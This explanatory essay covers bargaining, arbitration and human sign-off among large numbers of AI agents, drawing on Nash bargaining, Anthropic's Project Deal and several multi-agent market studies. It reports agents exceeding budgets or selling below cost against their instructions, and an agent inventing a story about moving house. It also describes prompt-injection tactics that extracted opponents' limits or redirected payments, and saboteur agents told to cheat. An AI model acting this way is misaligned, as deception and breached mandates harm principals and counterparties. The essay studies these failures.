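# Bargaining and arbitration among very large numbers of AI agents, and human sign-off on what they decide

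## What bargaining, arbitration and sign-off mean when the parties are AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, making offers or paying. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Some already shop for their users, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes Meta's product as one that also negotiates for its user. When the seller has an agent too, the two programs can work out terms that two people then have to abide by. Large numbers of such agents raise three questions: what terms the parties will agree on, who settles their disputes, and when a human has to approve the result. Economists, arbitrators and lawyers developed most of the vocabulary for these questions long before AI agents existed.

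### Two agents and a bicycle

Ruth wants to sell a used bicycle, Omar wants to buy one, and each has an AI agent to bargain for them. Ruth and Omar are the principals. A principal is the person or company an agent acts for, and is bound by the agent's valid acts. Ruth tells her agent to sell the bicycle this week, for cash, for at least 60 dollars. Once she records that instruction, it is a mandate, a grant of authority with its limits. Omar's mandate lets his agent pay up to 100 dollars.

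These words come from the law of agency, which has long dealt with human brokers and employees. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that, under the usual rules, a principal answers only for what the agent does within its actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what Ruth granted, and apparent authority is what Omar could reasonably infer from her behavior. If her agent sells the bicycle at 55, it has gone beyond the mandate, but Omar may still have a claim to the bicycle if Ruth had let buyers believe that the agent could name any price.

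A mandate for a bicycle is easy to write, but one for a family holiday is much harder because nobody can list in advance every preference that might matter. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the difficulty of writing a complete contract. They also note that instructions to agents are becoming broader, giving the example of an order to go and make a million dollars, and that it is unclear how reliably users will be able to limit what an agent does.

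Ruth's 60 is her reservation price, the worst price she would accept. A repair shop has offered her 60, so she does better by walking away from anything lower. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* defines the reservation point as the point where a party's best alternative becomes preferable to continuing the negotiation. Omar's reservation price is 100, because another dealer has an equally good bicycle for that. The range between the two prices is the bargaining zone, which the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School calls the zone of possible agreement. If Omar's limit had been 50, the zone would have been negative, and even the most skilled agents could not have arranged a sale that both owners should want.

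A positive zone does not guarantee a deal, though. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) describes each side preferring the deal to its best alternative as a minimally necessary condition. Two agents can have such a deal available and still bluff each other into walking away. Their principals are then left with the disagreement point, where Ruth takes the shop's 60 dollars and Omar pays the dealer 100.

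### Where in the zone the price should fall

Any price from 60 to 100 leaves neither party worse off than no deal. John Nash gave the standard theoretical answer to which price they should choose. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he measured each party's gain over no deal (the disagreement point) and showed that, under a few conditions, the solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

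At a price p, Ruth gains p − 60 and Omar gains 100 − p. The quantity to maximise is therefore

(p − 60) × (100 − p).

A price of 70 gives a product of 10 × 30 = 300, and a price of 90 gives 30 × 10 = 300. A price of 80 gives 20 × 20 = 400. This is the highest possible product because the slope of the expression, 160 − 2p, is zero only at p = 80.

Nash derived the product rule from conditions that any reasonable solution should satisfy. No other available deal should make both parties better off. If the two parties' positions are mirror images, their gains should be equal. And if the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it when other deals are removed from the list. Maximising the product is the only rule that meets all of these conditions, given that each person's scale of satisfaction has no natural unit.

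The bicycle example needs little of this theory. Ruth and Omar have 40 dollars to share, and every dollar that Ruth gives up goes to Omar, so their positions are symmetric. Splitting the full amount equally gives them 20 dollars each. Nash notes that whenever money is a fair measure of what both sides want, each takes the same profit.

The product is useful when the parties swap things they value differently. In Nash's example, two men called Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product is 60, and no other swap has one that high. The two gains are on separate scales, so they don't show that Bill did better than Jack. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double every product and leave the winning swap the same. If the gains were added instead,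 changing one man's units could change which swap has the highest total. Agents that trade a later delivery date for a lower price, or a warranty for cash up front, are more often in Bill and Jack's position than in Ruth and Omar's.

The outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose a neighbour offers Ruth 70 for the bicycle. The product becomes (p − 70) × (100 − p), and its peak moves from 80 to 85. Ruth gets five dollars more, although Omar values the bicycle exactly as before. An agent that can collect fifty outside offers in a minute can therefore change the bargain before it makes any argument to the other side.

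The figure of 80 is best treated as a benchmark for judging who did well and by how much, because real agents may not bargain as Nash assumed. His bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and each fully knows what the other wants. Omar's agent has every reason to conceal the 100. Agents also differ in skill, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early research in which the more capable assistants won better deals for their users. Still, Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models bargained in rough agreement with a related theory in which the parties take turns making offers.

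Owners can also prevent a deal through the instructions they give their agents. Ruth may see that a stubborn agent gets a better price and instruct hers to refuse anything under 80. If Omar's agent treats 80 as her true minimum, the Nash price rises to 90. But Omar can likewise cap his agent at 70. Then no price is acceptable to both agents, and Omar doesn't get a bicycle that is worth 40 dollars more to him than to Ruth. People have always sent tough negotiators, but they could only choose among the humans available. Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent's preferences can, in theory, be chosen freely, and they warn of a race to the bottom in which both sides' toughness destroys the gains from trade.

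### Who decides when the parties disagree

Suppose the agents do settle on 80, and Omar then finds a crack in the frame. There are several ways to deal with the dispute, which can usefully be ordered by who makes the final decision.

Ruth and Omar may keep the decision for themselves. Their agents then bargain again, this time over a refund, and either side can refuse. In mediation, a third party listens and proposes terms, perhaps 15 dollars back, but cannot impose them. In arbitration, Ruth and Omar agree in advance to accept a third party's decision, called the award, which binds them both even if one of them dislikes it. Their consent makes arbitration legitimate, and they usually give it in the contract, before either knows who will need arbitration.

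At the far end, nobody judges the particular case. The marketplace holds Omar's 80 dollars in escrow, which means a third party keeps the money until the parties complete the deal or someone decides their dispute. A program pays Ruth after 48 hours unless Omar has uploaded a photograph of a defect. Whoever wrote that rule made the decision months earlier, without seeing the bicycle. The rule is cheap and quick to apply, but it will sometimes be wrong in ways that a person looking at the frame would not be.

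The same choice arises in conflicts that are not about a broken promise. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistants settle the conflict themselves, with one paying the other to give way. An auction would instead settle it by rule, with the room going to the highest bidder.

An AI system could in principle fill any of these roles, including the arbitrator's, but the law might not enforce the result. Hadfield and Koh stress that voluntary trade already depends on property, contract and agency law, which people built for people. They argue that agents will need digital institutions to structure and adjudicate their transactions.

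### Four moments for a human decision

Human sign-off is a rule that a decision takes effect only when a named person, the signatory, approves it. Proposals for AI agents often include a promise that a human will stay in control, which can mean different things depending on when the human gets involved.

Ruth can decide before the bargaining starts by writing the mandate. Her agent then closes the sale alone within the mandate's limits, and she learns the price afterwards.

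Ruth can require her approval for the deal itself. Her agent may then haggle but may not accept an offer. When Omar's side offers 80, the agent passes the offer to Ruth, who can accept it, refuse it or send the agent back to ask for 85.

With ratification, Ruth decides after the two agents have agreed on everything (price, day, place, who pays for the new tyre) but before the deal binds. She confirms or rejects the finished bargain but does not edit it. Trade union members do the same when they vote on a contract their negotiators have brought back, and the power to reject can shift the terms the negotiators reach.

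She can instead decide on appeal. In that case the sale, or an arbitrator's award about it, has already taken effect, and Ruth asks a person with authority over the matter to undo it.

These arrangements differ in what happens if Ruth never looks at her phone. The sale stands under a mandate or a right of appeal, but there is no sale under approval or ratification. Strictly, only approval and ratification are sign-off on the deal. Ruth may also sign a mandate, but that signature grants permission before the deal exists. The same distinction applies to disputes, where an award drafted by an AI system may need a human arbitrator's signature or may take effect unless somebody complains.

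In practice a principal can mix them. Omar might let his agent pay up to 80 on its own but require it to ask him before paying more. The 80 is an approval threshold, the level of value or risk above which a decision must go to a person. Passing the decision to that person is called escalation.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that guardrails have to be in place before agents act, because autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant and real-time human oversight will often be impossible. That seems right, but it means relying almost entirely on the mandate, which is the document that people find hardest to write completely. If the mandate omits something important, every deal the agent makes will omit it too. Approval catches such gaps one deal at a time, provided that the person still reads what they are asked to approve.

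### Why numbers matter

With one buyer and one seller, any of these arrangements is workable. The difficulty comes from how quickly possible dealings multiply. Each of n agents could deal with n − 1 others, and counting that way includes every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2.

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents can form 499,500. Ten times as many agents means roughly a hundred times as many pairs. If half of the 1,000 only sell and the other half only buy, there are still 250,000 possible pairs (500 × 500). Deals can also involve three or more parties, and ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

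Most of these pairs will never have anything to trade. Among humans, most pairs that do still never meet because of transaction costs, which are the time, effort and money it takes to find a partner, agree on terms and enforce them. Ruth will not interview 500 buyers for an 80-dollar bicycle, but her agent might. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce such frictions substantially. If they do, the number of pairs becomes more than a theoretical limit on the number of deals. In the extreme case, where each of 1,000 agents makes one deal with every other and every deal needs approval, each principal receives 999 requests.

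More agents do not necessarily bring more independent judgment, either. Hadfield and Koh note that when many firms run copies of the same agent, its errors may repeat across all of them instead of averaging out. If a model is susceptible to a certain sales trick, for example, every copy of it is too.

The populations of AI agents now in use are far larger than a thousand. On 21 October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents since 8 September. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that a quarter of these people used the agent daily, and that the most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. By a stricter measure, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week,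 according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI's competing product, Dots, which can send email and make purchases through the accounts that a user connects, became available to $20-a-month subscribers and in Europe in early December, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

Ten million agents would form about 50 trillion possible pairs. But for now, a personal agent shopping online often has to use a website made for humans, with no agent on the other side. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for secure dealings between a consumer's agent and a business's agents. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects the market to move in that direction, but Osmonbekov also quotes her as predicting that adoption "will likely be uneven", since some businesses are wary of giving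 up their direct relationship with customers.

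## Project Deal: 69 agents trade real goods without asking their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 AI agents traded their owners' belongings with one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited the owners from its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Owners could control their agents only through the instructions they gave at the start, and could not approve, refuse or correct a deal once trading began.

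### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's standing instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. After the experiment, Anthropic gave each employee a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

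The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program picked agents at random to take turns, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents followed no fixed bargaining procedure. They wrote to each other in ordinary English, except for one that wrote as a cowboy down on his luck, at its owner's request. That agent was bargaining for a ten-year-old folding bicycle priced at about $75. It pointed out that the tires and a latch needed work and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and they closed at that price.

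Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, using the same people and interviews. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, then its smallest model, instead. People handed over goods only for the deals in Run A. They did not learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey.

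In Run A, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items listed. Sixty-nine agents can form 2,346 pairs, so more than nine in ten pairs made no deal. If both owners had needed to approve each deal, Anthropic's staff would have received 372 requests, an average of between five and six each over the week, which would not have been a burden. Anthropic chose to leave the owners out, and says in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

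Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. Anthropic cites such inventions as an example of what could go wrong if someone ran a similar system outside an experiment without more safeguards.

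### What the better model was worth

In the two mixed runs, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users and got better prices. To separate the effect of the model from that of the goods, Anthropic compared prices for the same item across runs, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each gap is about a fifth of the median price of $12. Over five or six deals, a Haiku user would lose roughly $14.

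Some gaps were much wider. The same buyer paid $65 for a folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

The averages cover only completed deals. Anthropic notes that the estimates may overstate how much better Opus agents were at haggling if they were also better at finding promising partners. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but a difference of that size could be chance.

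It is hard to know how far these figures would hold in a larger market. If the same model makes the same mistake every time, a loss of $2.50 per deal would not average out, and would total $25,000 over 10,000 deals. But more rival bidders might protect a weak seller from its own low asking price. The two extra deals per person are even harder to project because they depend on how crowded the market is.

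### Would the owners have refused the worse deals?

The owners did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

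This suggests that people who cannot recognise a worse deal in hindsight may also miss one when an agent asks them to sign off on it.

The survey was in one respect an easier test than sign-off would be, because it showed owners their results from all four runs. Someone whose bicycle sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another could presumably have compared the two, but a real market has only one run. Even Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage only by repeating the same market and analysing 782 deals statistically.

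We can learn little else about sign-off from the survey. The owners ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, and those bundles contained different things. Someone who preferred the Haiku run may have got a book they really wanted and overpaid by two dollars, in which case their preference was hardly an error. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is also compatible with both a coin toss and three-quarters of people preferring what Opus gets them. The fairness averages could be misleading too. If the ends of the scale stood for seller and buyer, Haiku's cheap sales and expensive purchases would offset each other and leave the average near 4.

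Above all, nobody asked the owners whether they would accept a particular price or go without the deal. Suppose the bicycle's owner had a reservation price of $30. She would be better off selling at $38 than not selling, and would be right to approve the sale if those were her only options. A better agent would have got her $27 more, at a price the buyer would still have accepted, but she could not tell this by comparing the offer with her reservation price. She would need another figure, such as what similar bicycles had sold for recently, and could then send her agent back to ask for more.

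The second snowboard is a different kind of mistake, because its new owner needed no market data to see the problem. He knew he already had a snowboard, but that had not come up in his interview. If he had been asked to approve the purchase, he would probably have caught the mistake, as long as he was still reading the requests.

### How much the instructions matter

Some owners had told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Anthropic also found no reliable effect of bargaining hard on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

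A much larger experiment did find that instructions matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

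The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, but each one involved only two agents. The total is what one gets if every agent meets every other agent once in each role:

254 × 253 + 3 × 197 × 196 = 180,098.

The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less for themselves in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. In negotiations with several issues to trade off, the extra deals outweighed the worse terms, so warm agents earned more overall. One contestant instructed an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

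These results are correlations among instructions that people chose to write, in one-off encounters where nobody had a reputation to protect. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh also quotes a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating anyway.

The results of the competition and Project Deal can be reconciled. Each finalist's agent took part in 1,176 negotiations, enough to detect fairly small effects, while Project Deal had 69 owners. The contestants were also trying to win and had time to test and revise what they wrote, whereas Anthropic's employees each gave one short interview, and some wanted to seem nice to their colleagues.

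Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, also found that it matters who writes an agent's instructions. In their experimental marketplace, this affected the outcome as much as shared information or code did, and often more. They call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with theirs.

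An instruction about patience can have a particularly large effect. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations, each between one buyer and one supplier, over how much to order and what to pay. They gave both agents a number for each side's patience. A value of 0.9 means that a deal is worth 90% as much if it is reached one round later. Among the factors that the design varied, these numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the gains.

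An owner could therefore tell an agent to act more patient than the owner is. This has the same weakness as Ruth's instruction to refuse anything under 80 for her bicycle. Liang and Xu's agents knew both numbers for certain, but in an open market the other side would have to learn of the agent's patience and believe in it.

### Unequal agents and broken limits

Project Deal compared two models from one company. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested nine models, all now old, from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each negotiation, one agent tried to sell another a car, an electronic device or a piece of real estate. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale.

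The researchers used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, as the baseline. Weaker models earned 7% to 14% less when selling to DeepSeek-R1 and paid 1% to 2% more when buying. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so real estate dominates these percentages, and they are a poor guide to what a weak agent would cost somebody buying a phone.

In Liang and Xu's experiments, the more capable agent did not always get the better deal. Capability did help when both models came from OpenAI. Replacing GPT-5.2 as the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, reduced the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. Across companies, though, a model's maker was a better predictor of its share than its capability. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers took on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and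 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship is highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Liang and Xu did not test Claude, so their results do not overturn Anthropic's estimates, but they do mean that an owner cannot count on the most capable model to get the best price.

Agents also made deals that their instructions had forbidden. In the consumer experiment, buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model, and sellers sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had the highest rate of both. No buyer exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price, but some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend and ended up paying more than the list price.

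More capable models made almost no such errors in Liang and Xu's experiment. All the models had instructions to reject contracts that lost money for one side, but the least capable group accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the flagships. Liang and Xu left out human sign-off and other safeguards to see how the models would behave without them.

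A check before signing would work well against this kind of error, and it would not need a human. In the experiment each unit costs the supplier 30. If its agent agrees to deliver 50 units for a total of 1,400, the supplier's profit is

1,400 − (30 × 50) = −100.

A program can do that sum for every contract and either block the ones that fail or refer them to a person. Liang and Xu consider automated profit checks necessary for weaker models. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the consumer experiment, suggests delegating less and using AI shopping agents only to search for information (quoted in Smith, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*).

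### What the final price leaves out

A deal can pass a profit check and satisfy the owner even if the agent bargained badly. "Inject+Voss", one of the competition's best agents at claiming value, sent opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening one to their best and final one, and said that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. This is prompt injection, which means slipping an AI system instructions that its owner never gave. Inject+Voss then pushed back on any offer worse than those the opponent had revealed. The resulting price could still fall within the opponent's mandate, so an owner asked to approve it would see an acceptable number and no sign that the agent had given away its limit.

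Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* that very different ways of bargaining can produce similar totals. They had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. As in Bill and Jack's barter, players could gain by trading because they valued the colors differently. They then replayed the games with language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that update their estimates of the other players' values after each acceptance or refusal.

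The Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80% of the possible gains. In the version with three colors, GPT-4o got 62% and the human players 59%. People and language models traded differently, though, so the similar scores don't show that GPT-4o is a fair substitute for a human trader. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five for one, and the other models usually accepted.

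Each group contained only one kind of player, so GPT-4o bargained only with other copies of itself. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent could exploit its generosity. The language models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less readily.

They suggest that people could review agents' final decisions to check that those decisions suit the social context. But a reviewer would have to see the offers as well as the result to spot an agent that concedes too much. In Project Deal, that would have meant reading five or six conversations per owner, plus any that ended without a deal.

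## What happens to bargaining as the number of agents grows

The agents in Project Deal could pay in dollars, so an agent selling a snowboard didn't need a buyer who also owned something its principal wanted. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas tested trade without money. They gave each agent one good and a desire for another, and let every agent take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted. Two agents managed this easily, but in markets of 8 to 12 agents, the success rate was below 50%.

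### Three people, three goods and no deal

Suppose Ruth has a bicycle and wants a guitar, Omar has a tent and wants a bicycle, and Lena has a guitar and wants a tent. All three could get what they want by trading together, but no two of them would swap, because in each pair only one person has what the other wants. Barter between two people requires what economists call a coincidence of wants, where each has what the other wants.

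Ruth can get around this by taking the tent anyway and swapping it for Lena's guitar. The tent is then a medium of exchange, which QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes as a good that someone accepts to trade away later. But Ruth's agent has to know about Lena and trust that she will still want a tent when it arrives.

The odds get worse as the market grows. If each agent wants the good of one other agent, picked at random, the chance that this other agent wants its good in return is

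1 / (N − 1).

A match is certain with two agents, but the chance falls to 1 in 7 with eight and 1 in 11 with twelve. The number of pairs that might have to talk rises from 1 to 28 and then 66.

Krishnan and Imas tried two remedies before introducing money. They added a central planner to supply the overview that the traders lacked, but it helped only slightly. They also let agents write IOUs, which did not help much either. Agents could in principle have passed a reliable agent's IOU from hand to hand like a banknote, and the models could explain in conversation that this would be smart, but they never did it.

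Then they set up an exchange where agents could make bids and offers in money, and every trade cleared. If Ruth, Omar and Lena each start with one token and every good costs one token, they can all buy what they want and still end with one token. Nobody has to discover that their wants form a loop. Each agent deals only with the exchange, so the number of relationships grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of the number of pairs.

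Sending messages through the exchange saves little with eight agents. The exchange received 23 messages and sent 23, a total of 46, while the 28 pairs would need 56 to write to each other once in each direction. But if traffic stayed at about six messages per agent, 1,000 agents would need fewer than 6,000 messages through the exchange, compared with 999,000 between pairs.

The test was small. Krishnan and Imas describe the models only as state of the art, and they acknowledge that their exchange worked without problems and that prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with a study of people. *Money and Barter in the Field* (Wong, 2025) examined a Toronto barter community whose members could also pay with a token redeemable at local stores. When the supply of tokens rose fivefold, total trades rose by around 57%, all from token trades, while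 barter stayed the same.

### A hub can also work without money

Agents don't need money for every kind of exchange. An ordinary program can solve Ruth's problem with a procedure called top trading cycles. Every agent points to the owner of the good it wants most, and the program follows the pointers until it finds a loop. Ruth points to Lena, Lena to Omar and Omar to Ruth. Everyone in the loop gets the good they wanted and leaves, and the program repeats the process with whoever remains. So although Krishnan and Imas's planner failed, planning without prices can work, at least when each agent has one good to swap.

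*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares such procedures with free negotiation. Each market had five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies, and the agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper calls an outcome stable if no job seeker and company both preferred each other to the matches they got.

One of the procedures, deferred acceptance, is designed to produce stable matches. Each job seeker applies to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps its favourite applicant and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Matches become final only when the applications stop. Under this procedure, at least 86% of outcomes were stable in every setting, compared with at most 60% in any setting when agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs.

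Free negotiation did much better when job seekers could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings it produced stable matches 99% or 100% of the time. But every agent in the experiment knew everyone else's preferences, which would no longer be plausible with ten million agents.

The central procedures also had a weakness, because they depend on what agents report. If job seekers rank the companies truthfully, top trading cycles guarantees them an efficient outcome, meaning that none of them could do better without another doing worse. In some of the job-market settings, fewer than half of the procedure's outcomes were efficient, presumably because agents had misreported their preferences.

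### More offers, worse choices

Most shopping agents will have money but will have difficulty finding out who sells what. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace*. The smaller version had 33 customer agents and 99 business agents, and the larger had 100 and 300. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search the listings, question businesses, receive priced proposals and pay for one.

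The scoring gave customers no credit for a partial match. If a customer wanted a restaurant with outdoor seating and a dish that cost $11 on average, getting both was worth $22, twice the average price of the food. A customer who paid $11 for the dish therefore gained $11 if the restaurant had outdoor seating and lost $11 if it didn't.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best total customers could have achieved. The agents did worse with ordinary keyword search, but the leading models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

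An agent can do worse with a longer list of search results. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100 in the larger market, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer list. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them but did not make better purchases as a result.

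The researchers suspect that part of the decline occurs because agents choose too hastily. A longer list contains more businesses that don't fit the request, some of those reply early, and the agents tended to take whichever proposal came first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor (it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%).

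Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, so these rates don't measure how much the customers lost by it. But a restaurant that learns of the habit has more reason to speed up its offers than to improve its food. Human sign-off would be a weak remedy, because the principal would never see the offers her agent hadn't waited for.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents by putting fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strong prompt injection had some success against Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often sent all their payments to the attacker.

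All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Microsoft's later talk on *Magentic Marketplace* repeats the findings without adding newer models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Related work suggests that the order of options still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, found a strong bias towards options that come first, and *PriceBench* (2026) measures a model's preferences only after a test shows that order doesn't sway its choices. *BazaarBench* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-5.5, but it looks for safety failures in second-hand markets. Each of its main markets has 100 agents and runs for 30 simulated days.

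Gemini's habit of writing to everyone would become a problem if all agents shared it. In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Krishnan and Imas simulated customers looking for service providers, such as someone to repair a historic staircase. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, so the total number of answers fell by about four-fifths. Net welfare dropped by 88%. Sending a request takes a customer's agent almost no effort, but the provider has to use computing power for every answer. Adding prices recovered most of the loss, because agents could then show how strongly they wanted a match and didn't all have to message one another.

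### A mediator that guarantees delivery

The agents described so far all kept their side of the bargain. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, let agents cheat. Their market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each instructed to care only about its own total score. An agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each other good would therefore gain 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points. There was no money. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

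The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. From round 51, Ng and Shen added saboteurs that always cheated, first 4, then 8, and finally 16 out of 34 agents. Agents could talk freely in every condition, and seven added an institution.

| Condition | What it added | Average points per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Guaranteed exchange if both agents opt in | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
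| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | A public trust score | 1,105 |
| Court | Complaints for a fee, with fines and compensation | 852 |
| Sanctions | Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

The mediator worked more like escrow than like a human mediator, who would propose terms. At the start, agents suggested rules for it and voted on them. One possible rule was to carry out a trade if both parties delegated it to the mediator and cancel it if only one did. Each agent then chose whether to delegate each trade. If both did, the exchange happened simultaneously and neither could cheat. The service was free, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades.

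Four of the seven institutions did worse than having no institution. The court charged a fee for complaints and fined agents for invalid ones, so few agents complained. Sanctions required an agent to spend its own points to punish a cheat, and most preferred to leave that to others. Agents needed several steps to agree on a contract and still broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. The mediator prevented cheating in one step, without making honest agents worse off.

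The market with no institution also did better than one might expect. Its honest agents averaged 318 points in the first 50 rounds and 283 in the last 50, when nearly half of all agents were saboteurs. But each agent started with only seven to nine trading partners and had a record of how often every past partner had cheated. In a market of millions, most partners would be strangers, so an agent would often have no record of them.

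Ng and Shen then tested the mediator's market against cleverer saboteurs, language models instructed to lower everyone else's score. Under the most effective version of their instructions, the sixth, the saboteurs cited a real trade and added a motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with tempting offers they didn't intend to honor. Honest agents scored 13.3% lower than in the run against simple cheats, but the market never collapsed.

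That 13.3% is hard to interpret because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' scores by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those saboteurs accidentally helped trade, but two runs of the same market might also differ by that much. That possibility makes the mediator's 15% lead over network rewiring less certain. Its 29% lead over communication alone is more convincing, though it too comes from a single model and a market of at most 34 agents.

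### When the agents set the prices

Krishnan and Imas's exchange had fixed prices in the run they describe. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), the agents set prices, and many of the firms went bankrupt.

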